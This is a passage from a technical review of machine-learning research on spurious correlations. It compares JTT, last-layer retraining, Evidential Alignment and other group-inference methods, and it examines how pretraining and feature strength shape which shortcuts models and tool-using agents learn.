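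| Share of validation set | Waterbirds images (waterbirds on land) | JTT on Waterbirds | CelebA images (blond men) | JTT on CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,199 (133) | 86.7% | 19,867 (182) | 81.1% |
| One fifth | 240 (27) | 84.0% | 3,973 (36) | 81.1% |
| One tenth | 119 (13) | 86.9% | 1,987 (18) | 81.1% |
| One twentieth | 60 (7) | 76.0% | 993 (9) | 82.2% |

A twentieth of the labels was enough on CelebA. On Waterbirds a tenth was enough, but a twentieth lowered worst-group accuracy by more than ten points. (A caption in the paper wrongly attributes this drop to CelebA.) With only seven waterbirds on land, a single image changes the measured accuracy on that group by 14 points, so settings can easily look best by chance.

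These results support the view that a small labelled set is enough to tune JTT, but the search was narrow. Liu and colleagues tried only 40, 50 and 60 epochs on Waterbirds, all within the range that works, and only one or two epochs on the other datasets. They did not test whether the labels could be used to rule out a first model trained for 20 or 100 epochs. Someone with a new dataset would have to search more widely, and each additional candidate increases the chance that a poor setting scores well by luck.

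Labelling also usually takes more work than it does with the Waterbirds validation set. Each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds in that set, so 119 of its images include about 13 waterbirds on land. In a random sample with the same mix as the training data, someone would have to label about 1,100 images to find that many. Collecting a balanced sample takes less work, but only someone who already suspects that the background matters would know to balance it.

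### Two validation images per minority group

Delzer and Bender (2026) show how unreliable tuning becomes when labelled examples are even scarcer. They compare five ways of correcting a network after ordinary training, but do not test JTT or any other method that stops a first model early. Four of the five use group labels both to make the correction and to choose settings. In eight of the nine datasets, the 200 validation images included only two from each minority group.

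Delzer and Bender chose settings by average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the four groups. Each minority group has two validation images, so one of these images changes the mean by 12.5 points. A model with 50% accuracy on a minority group will classify both images correctly a quarter of the time, so a search over many settings is likely to find some that score well by chance.

The study contains several examples of such errors:

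- One method removes the shortcut's direction from the features in a chosen layer. On a hair-colour task from CelebA, validation accuracy was highest at layer 1, but test accuracy was highest at layer 6.
- On a set of microscope images of ovarian follicles, the settings chosen for this method gave an average group accuracy of 76.6% on the test set. Changing only the way it calculates the shortcut's direction would have given 81.1%.
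- Another method, which penalizes sensitivity to the shortcut, reached 68.7% on a smile-recognition task with true group labels and 57.0% with labels guessed by clustering. One of the 20 candidates with the best validation scores would have come close to the higher figure, so the wrong labels did most of their damage by misleading the choice of settings.

Group DRO had fewer settings to choose and gave more consistent results. Searching over more settings can therefore be harmful when the validation set is too small to judge them.

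### Whether to use the labels for retraining instead

Pezeshki and colleagues argue that relying on group-labelled validation data defeats the purpose of group inference. Anyone who can label this data already knows the shortcut and could use the same examples to retrain the network's last layer.

With validation sets of the usual size, the evidence supports this objection. In results that Ye and colleagues compiled, retraining the last layer on half of the group-labelled validation data gave worst-group accuracy of 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA. JTT, which used the group labels only for tuning, reached 86.7% and 81.1%. JTT was slightly better on MultiNLI, with 72.6% against 70.8%.

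Joshi and colleagues found a similar advantage for retraining the last layer on SpuCoSun, their set of scenes with pasted objects. Retraining reached 68.2% with the fast shortcut and 67.3% with the slow one, while JTT reached 63.5% and 55.8%. Both methods had the same group labels, so the labels helped more when used for retraining than for choosing when to stop.

The objection is weaker when only a few labelled examples exist. Delzer and Bender retrained the last layer on eight images per group in eight of their datasets, and the change in average group accuracy ranged from −1.2 to +7.9 points. With 93 images per group on the follicle dataset, it rose by 10.2 points. This was a hard test for retraining because the images came from the training set, and the network already classified nearly all of the images in the small sets correctly, which left little error to learn from.

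A very small labelled set may be more useful for tuning than for retraining a last layer, because choosing between a few settings should require less information than fitting thousands of weights. JTT's success with 119 labelled images on Waterbirds fits this explanation. To test it properly, researchers would have to give JTT and last-layer retraining the same few dozen labelled examples and let JTT search a realistic range of stopping times.

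The other part of the objection is that the person labelling must already know the shortcut. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and it is true of ordinary group labels. But people can also help by judging an image's class. In Delzer and Bender's study, the most consistently successful method alters an image until the network changes its prediction, then has a teacher judge whether the class has really changed. If it hasn't, the method adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. How often the teacher agrees that the class has changed determines when training stops.

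The teacher has to recognise the class but doesn't have to know the shortcut in advance. This method had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets, but it brought no improvement on one version of a tumour dataset. Delzer and Bender trained a network on balanced data to act as the teacher, so they did not test how well a person would do.

XRM and uLA choose their settings without group labels or a teacher. But their criteria are useful only if the underlying networks follow the shortcut, so they cannot be used to test independently the assumption that shortcuts are learned first.

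### Choosing settings by class accuracy

Ye and colleagues choose settings without group labels by using worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on the class where the model does worst. Their method, Evidential Alignment, does not require stopping a first model early. It starts with an ordinarily trained network, retrains the last layer twice on half of the validation set, and keeps the other half for choosing settings.

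In the first round, the last layer learns to output an amount of evidence e_k for each of the K classes, which cannot be negative. The method then calculates how uncertain the network is about each example:

$$u=\frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(e_k+1)}.$$

With two classes, u is 1 if there is no evidence for either and 0.2 if the evidence adds up to 8. In the second round, examples the network classified correctly get a weight of 1, and misclassified ones get a weight of u. The method also draws equally from each class and discourages large changes to the layer.

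Evidential Alignment reached 92.2% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, 84.4% on CelebA and 74.5% on MultiNLI, all higher than the scores of JTT tuned with group labels. Ye and colleagues list Learning from Failure among the methods that use no group labels, but the scores they give for it on Waterbirds and CelebA come from Liu and colleagues, who tuned it with group labels.

The uncertainty weights are unlikely to explain the success on Waterbirds. Ye and colleagues describe them as increasing the weight of misclassified examples, but u cannot exceed 1, so a misclassified example never counts for more than a correct one. The validation images probably matter more. The background does not predict the bird in these images, so even ordinary retraining on them would make the last layer rely less on the background.

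Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds also rose from 83.0% to 92.2% as the share of validation data used for retraining increased from 10% to 50%. Average accuracy stayed between 95.0% and 96.3%, so it would not have revealed the difference. Changing the network also affected worst-group accuracy, which was 86.4% or 86.8% with a vision transformer, depending on its pretraining.

The balanced backgrounds also make worst-class accuracy unusually informative on Waterbirds. Suppose a model's accuracy on waterbirds on land falls from 90% to 50% and nothing else changes. Its accuracy on all waterbirds falls by 20 points in the validation set, where half of them are on land, but would fall by only 2 points in data with the same mix as the training set. Ye and colleagues used no group labels for tuning, but the way the validation set was assembled gave them much of the same information.

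CelebA is a stricter test because men make up only 6% of the blond people in its validation set. A 40-point fall in accuracy on blond men would lower accuracy on the blond class by 2.4 points. Worst-class accuracy may still have helped because blond people are the harder class regardless of gender. In Liu and colleagues' results for ordinary training, accuracy was 47.2% on blond men and 89.1% on blond women, but at least 95% on both non-blond groups. Settings that improve accuracy on blond people are therefore likely to help blond men. Worst-class accuracy would be much less useful for detecting errors on a small minority group in a class that the model otherwise classifies well.

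Li and colleagues also use class accuracies to tune their bias amplification method, choosing the model with the smallest difference between classes. According to Ye and colleagues, the method's worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI was 70.8% with this criterion and 71.2% when tuned with group labels. On CivilComments, the two scores were the same. Tuning without group labels therefore does not always cause the large losses that Liu and colleagues measured.

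### Higher learning rates instead of early stopping

Another option is to train a single model in a way that weakens the shortcut, without having to choose a stopping time. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) tests this with ordinary training and no group labels. Most of its networks trained at a constant learning rate until they fitted every training example. Higher learning rates improved accuracy on test data without the spurious correlation by roughly 15 to 20 points on Colored MNIST, Corrupted CIFAR-10 and a set of paired images. They also improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA and Waterbirds.

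The researchers compared the learning rate with batch size, momentum, penalties on large weights and two other changes to the training objective. A high learning rate did as well as or better than these alternatives on accuracy, use of core features and network compressibility taken together. Combining it with a penalty on large weights sometimes worked even better.

Their explanation relies on the shortcut-first premise. While the network is following the shortcut, a high learning rate makes its outputs grow quickly, so it becomes very confident in its wrong answers on minority examples. If the margin is k on every majority example and −k on every minority example, the losses are

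$$\text{majority: }\log(1+e^{-k}),\qquad \text{minority: }\log(1+e^{k}).$$

At a correlation strength of 95%, minority examples account for 18% of the total loss when k = 1 and 92% when k = 4. With k = 4, training therefore pushes the network strongly away from the shortcut, even though nobody has identified the minority examples. In the experiments, accuracy on the unbiased test data was closely related to the largest share of the loss that came from minority examples at any point in training.

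The study gives no way to choose the learning rate without group information. The researchers raised it until training became unstable or test accuracy dropped sharply, and most of their experiments used test data without the correlation. Ordinary validation accuracy might sometimes be enough, since higher rates also improved standard test accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. But using validation data that contain the same strong shortcut could lead to the wrong rate, just as using average accuracy led to the wrong settings for JTT.

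A high learning rate could also make group inference harder. If it pushes the first model away from the shortcut sooner, the model's mistakes will point to the minority groups for less time. JTT's best settings on Waterbirds and CelebA used the lowest learning rate that Liu and colleagues tried, which is consistent with this. However, the first and final models shared that rate, so the search may have favoured it because it suited the final model.

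## How pretraining changes which feature is learned first

Most theorems about which feature a network learns first assume that training starts from random weights, but most group inference experiments start from a pretrained network, usually one trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Such a network may be able to distinguish ducks from sparrows and lakes from forests before it trains on any Waterbirds images.

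To adapt the network to a new task, researchers replace its last layer. The output is then

$$f(x)=\sum_j w_j\,\varphi_j(x),$$

where the numbers φ_j(x) are the features that the pretrained network computes and the weights w_j are new. If the features already include both the bird and the background, training doesn't have to build either. "Learned first" then means that the new classifier gives one of them a large weight first. The linear model with three shortcut strengths, described earlier, is a simple picture of this. Its two inputs play the role of the pretrained features, and the scale b is the size at which pretraining has stored the shortcut. The picture is only approximate because fine-tuning usually changes the features as well.

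On Waterbirds, a pretrained network can already represent the bird before training starts, but the classifier still relies more on the background. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) took ResNet-50, a common image network, with its ImageNet weights and trained only a new last layer on Waterbirds images from equally large groups. Worst-group accuracy was 88.2%, although the rest of the network had never trained on Waterbirds. Yet the ordinary model that Sagawa and colleagues had trained for one pass through the data misclassified nearly all of its worst group, though class imbalance probably contributed. The shortcut-first premise can still hold for a pretrained network if it refers to the order in which the classifier uses features.

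### The same datasets with and without pretraining

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel trained ResNet-50 from both ImageNet-pretrained and random weights on Waterbirds and on image pairs in which the class was truck or car. After each epoch, they measured how well a linear probe, fitted on up to 2,000 images from balanced groups, could decode the core feature.

The core feature was easy to decode from the pretrained networks from the start of training. Throughout training, their predictions followed the shortcut less than those of randomly initialized networks did. This held for shortcuts of different complexity, from a handwritten 0 or 1 to a picture of a dress or coat. Strengthening the spurious correlation did little additional harm.

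The image pairs may make pretraining look especially protective. ImageNet contains many cars and trucks but no collection of handwritten digits, so pretraining prepared the network more for the core feature than for the shortcut. The result could be the opposite when the shortcut is common in the pretraining data and the core feature is rare, for instance in tasks with satellite images or X-rays, which look little like the photographs in ImageNet.

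If a pretrained model never relies heavily on the shortcut, its early mistakes contain less information about the minority groups and are less useful for group inference. This is harmless if the final model does well on those groups, but Qiu, Kuang and Goel caution that pretraining makes it harder to evaluate methods meant to remove shortcuts.

### Whether pretraining hides differences between methods

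Joshi, Yang and colleagues (2023) make this criticism more strongly in *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild*, the first version of the SpuCo benchmark. They ran the main methods on Waterbirds from both starting points, tuning all of them on group-labelled validation data. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | ImageNet weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, best of three versions | 80.1% | 23.5% |
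| JTT | 83.1% | 15.7% |
| EIIL | 83.5% | 45.5% |
| SPARE | 91.6% | 50.6% |
| Last layer retrained on balanced groups | 90.6% | 50.8% |
| Balancing the true groups | 88.1% | 50.6% |

Random guessing would give 50%, so even perfect knowledge of the groups did not produce a useful classifier when training started from random weights. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to the small number of training images and the difficulty of telling the birds apart. They argue that when a method succeeds with ImageNet weights, one cannot tell whether the method led the network to learn the core feature or only made better use of what pretraining had supplied.

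Starting from random weights also affects the two stages of group inference differently. One version of ordinary training reached 88.5% average accuracy and 12.8% on the worst group, as expected from a model that relies mainly on the background. Such a model is close to ideal for the first stage, guessing the groups. But accurate guesses are of little use if the final model cannot learn to recognise the birds, and on Waterbirds it needs pretraining to do so.

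Training on Waterbirds from random weights is no better a test, because every method fails. Joshi and colleagues built SpuCoAnimals, which has 42,000 training photographs of birds and dogs, and trained a smaller network on it from random weights. Ordinary training reached 9.5% worst-group accuracy, JTT 11.8%, EIIL 12.9% and SPARE 31.2%, while balancing the true groups reached 41.1%. JTT closed about 7% of the gap between ordinary training and balancing, and SPARE about 69%.

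JTT and SPARE were 8.5 points apart on Waterbirds with pretraining and 19.4 points apart on SpuCoAnimals without it. Pretraining may explain part of that difference, but SpuCoAnimals is also larger and has four classes and two shortcuts. Running the same methods on SpuCoAnimals with and without pretraining would test the effect directly.

### Retraining only the last layer

If the core feature is already in the network, a new last layer may be enough to use it. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, by Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson, turns this idea into a method called deep feature reweighting:

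1. Train a network by ERM on the original data.
2. Discard its last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Fit a new last layer by logistic regression on a small dataset in which all groups are equally common. A penalty pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.

The researchers repeat the third step on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

One study checked that ordinary networks contain the core feature by training ResNet-50 from ImageNet weights on versions of Waterbirds with different correlation strengths. It then tested each network on normal images and on birds against a plain grey background.

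| Background matches the bird in training | Worst-group accuracy, normal images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Without a misleading background, the three networks recognised birds about equally well. Even the network trained on no minority images used the bird when the background was uninformative.

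Pretraining could explain this result, since the network could already recognise many birds. But Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar result in networks trained from random weights on pairs of images, with a handwritten 0 or 1 as the shortcut. When the shortcut always held, the networks' worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new last layer still recovered the core feature well when that feature was another digit or an item of clothing. When it was a car or truck, which is much harder to recognise than a digit, the new layer recovered it well only if the training data contained some exceptions to the shortcut.

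Qiu, Kuang and Goel looked at how retraining changes the weights. The table gives the average last-layer weights of the core-feature neurons and the shortcut neurons in their networks for Boolean functions.

| | Parity: core, shortcut | Staircase: core, shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 1.53, 0.97 | 1.38, 0.77 |
| Retrained on the correlated data | 0.57, 0.16 | 0.17, 0.08 |
| Retrained on balanced groups | 0.57, 0.01 | 0.17, 0.01 |

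Retraining on balanced groups almost removed the shortcut's influence on the output. Retraining on the original, correlated data also increased the influence of the core feature relative to the shortcut, but by much less. The improvement was largest early in training, when the network had not yet learned to rely on the core feature on its own.

A new last layer can use only the features that the rest of the network already computes. When an object's shape and surface texture match different classes, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classifies by shape in 21.4% of cases. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by retraining the last layer on images whose textures had been replaced. Training the whole network on such images gives 81.4%.

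### What robustness methods change in the network

Group DRO and similar methods train the whole network, so they could improve its features, its last layer or both. To separate the two effects, Izmailov and colleagues compared networks trained in the ordinary way with networks trained by methods that use group or class labels, on six datasets of photographs, satellite images, X-rays and text. They retrained every network's last layer on balanced held-out data. If a method had produced better features, its networks should still have performed better after this step.

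On Waterbirds, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1% for ordinary training, but changed it only from 90.6% to 90.0% for group DRO. Across all the datasets, no method beat ordinary training by more than one or two points after retraining. Except on satellite images where the test data came from later years, retraining did not improve the best group DRO networks, evidently because their last layers were already close to optimal.

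Early stopping and stronger penalties on large weights likewise affected accuracy mainly through the last layer. Stopping early often improved a network's own worst-group accuracy but made little difference to how well a retrained last layer could use the features. For JTT, this suggests that the stopping time of a pretrained first model may affect mainly how much weight the classifier gives each feature, and to a lesser extent which features the model learns.

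The choice of pretrained network had a larger effect. With ConvNeXt Large, a stronger network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, retraining only the last layer gave 94.0% on Waterbirds. Fine-tuning the whole network first raised this to only 94.3%. Izmailov and colleagues point out that the larger ImageNet includes many of the Waterbirds species as classes, and they advise against using Waterbirds as a main test of feature learning. Fine-tuning helped more on other datasets, and on CelebA it raised the best result from 88.3% to 92.2%.

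Fine-tuning can also remove information about the shortcut. On CelebA, gender became harder to read from the features of many networks as they learned to classify hair colour. This may help explain why GEORGE identified blond men more accurately using features from a separately pretrained network than using features from its own first model.

### What is left for group inference to do

Izmailov and colleagues did not compare any methods that infer groups, so their result does not directly show how JTT or SPARE changes a network. But it suggests that if ordinary training produces good enough features, inferred groups are needed only to correct the weights in the last layer.

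The AFR method holds back part of the training data, trains an ordinary network on the rest, and then retrains the last layer on the held-back examples, giving more weight to those with a high loss. As in XRM, holding examples back prevents memorization from lowering their losses. AFR doesn't require a period in which the network has learned the shortcut but not the core feature, but the trained network must rely on the shortcut enough that minority examples have higher losses.

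Networks trained on both images and text can also be used to guess the groups. *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (2025) uses CLIP to compare each training image with written descriptions of the shortcut. It assigns group labels based on the matches, then gives more weight to groups that the classifier gets wrong. Guessing the groups this way doesn't require assuming which feature is learned first, but someone has to know the shortcut well enough to describe it.

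*Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) also applies the older approach to these models, including JTT and AFR in a comparison on two versions of CLIP. But its datasets are Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift, and CLIP probably already represents their birds, faces, cats and dogs well. Success on these datasets would therefore be weak evidence that the methods work when pretraining has not supplied the core feature.

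Pretraining on more data has not made shortcuts harmless. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested large models that answer questions about images on a wider range of shortcuts than the usual benchmarks cover, and the best model scored 37.9%. The benchmark measures whether models make these mistakes, not whether inferred groups could correct them.

### Feature strength in language models

Experiments on language models show more directly which of a model's existing features a new classifier relies on. In one, researchers fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model to separate Spanish code from English prose. Language and type of text both predicted the training labels perfectly. The model classified by language when given Spanish prose and English code, where the two features predict different labels.

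The researchers repeated this with 37 features of text, including capital letters, hedging, emotional tone and whether the text contains lies. These gave 663 usable pairs, and each pair could be correlated in two ways. For features A and B, they measured the preference

$$\Delta(A,B)=\text{average of }\log\frac{P(\text{label indicated by }A)}{P(\text{label indicated by }B)}$$

over the two kinds of text missing from training. A positive value means that the classifier follows A. They then gave every feature a single strength s, chosen so that

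$$\Delta(A,B)\approx s_A-s_B.$$

This works like a rating in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result.

To test the ratings, they left out one pair at a time, calculated the strengths from the other pairs and predicted which feature would win. The prediction was right for 92.4% of the pairs with fine-tuning and for 96.5% with linear probes on the model's internal activations. The strengths therefore measure how readily a model uses a feature, and they can be calculated without knowing how much harm the feature does in the pair being predicted. Nam and colleagues originally argued that only easier shortcuts are harmful, but without such a measure.

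The strongest features included the language of the text and "leetspeak", in which digits replace letters throughout. Lying, harmful advice, flattery and references to being an AI were among the weakest. In one test, a classifier that could use either emotional tone or lying was given a flatly written passage about tides in which every sentence was false. It classified the passage by tone, with odds of about 270 to 1. Harmful advice became a stronger feature in a model with 27 billion parameters, but the other safety-related features gained less.

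For a probe, a short calculation explains most of the ranking. Let d_A be the difference between the model's average activations for texts with and without feature A, and let d_B be the same for B. A simple probe trained on texts that have both features or neither points in the direction d_A + d_B. A text with A but not B lies at (d_A − d_B)/2 from the overall average, so its score is

$$(d_A+d_B)\cdot\frac{d_A-d_B}{2}=\frac{\lVert d_A\rVert^2-\lVert d_B\rVert^2}{2}.$$

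The probe relies on whichever feature changes the activations more. Yang and colleagues' theory of early training in randomly initialized networks also compares squared lengths, but here pretraining has already set those lengths. Fine-tuning followed this rule less closely, and its ranking agreed only moderately with the probes' ranking (rank correlation 0.63).

Naming the feature to classify by in the prompt usually moved the fine-tuned model towards that feature but had little effect on probes. The instruction supplies information about the core feature that the labels lack, much as Lin and colleagues' argument requires.

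The experiment measures which feature the classifier relies on at the end of training, not when it starts using each one. It also cannot test group inference, since the training data contain no minority examples. But the researchers also tried adding one of the two missing groups, labelled by the weaker feature. This was enough for the classifier to handle the other missing group in 69% of cases. It failed consistently when one feature was much stronger than the other, mostly in pairs involving lying or similar behaviour. Finding one minority group may therefore not be enough when the core feature is much weaker than the shortcut.

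These results call for some caution because an AI system carried out most of the work. The researcher who wrote it up thought at least one conclusion was probably wrong, but gave the overall picture about an 80% chance of being right. When two features were nearly equal in strength, about 40% of the fine-tuned models used neither and gave the same label to almost every text.

### Misleading cues in tool-using agents

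A language model can also learn a shortcut for an intermediate decision, such as which tool to use. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. The model could search the web or run Python code, and it received a reward for a correct final answer. In each run, they added one irrelevant cue to all the factual questions, for which searching is useful. They then gave the model new mathematics problems with and without the cue. The table shows how often it searched the web on two sets of problems.

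| Cue | DeepMath: with cue, without | GSM8K: with cue, without |
|---|---|---|
| Label resembling a web index entry | 22.6%, 2.7% | 40.1%, 0.9% |
| Instruction to put the answer in tags | 23.4%, 1.7% | 9.5%, 0.0% |
| The word "reference" in brackets | 9.5%, 1.8% | 21.3%, 1.2% |

After training without a cue, the same additions raised the search rate by at most 1.8 points.

When Yang and colleagues instead attached code-related cues to the mathematics problems, the agent did not learn a similar habit of running Python on factual questions. During training, its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on mathematics. They conclude that a cue becomes a shortcut to a tool only if the agent has learned to use that tool well.

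The cue's meaning also affected how often the agent searched. Code-related cues attached to factual questions raised the search rate by at most 3.5 points, even though the agent had learned to search. A label that looks like a web index entry worked better, probably because the pretrained model already associated such text with searching.

This fits poorly with the idea that a network learns the shortcut before the task, since here the shortcut seems to depend on competence at the task. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers compared different runs and did not measure when the network learned each one within a run. Each result also comes from a single run of 30 training steps.

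In these runs, the extra searches depended strongly on correlation strength. With the answer-tag cue on DeepMath, they amounted to 21.7 points when all training questions with the cue were factual and 11.7 points when 80% were. There were none at 70%, and the difference was about 2 points or less at 50% and 60%.

A method that relies on finding mistakes could easily miss this behaviour. On GSM8K, the web index label raised the search rate by 39.2 points but lowered accuracy only from 84.4% to 83.0%, because the agent could search, ignore the result and still solve the problem. An error set based on final answers would therefore exclude most of the affected examples. The answer-tag cue lowered accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%.

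Yang and colleagues corrected the behaviour without inferring any groups. They used a second language model to judge whether each tool call was necessary to answer the question, and deducted half a point from the agent's reward for each unnecessary call. The extra searches almost disappeared, and accuracy on the mathematics problems did not fall. The researchers did not have to tell the judge what the cue was, but they did have to know that tool choice was the decision to check.
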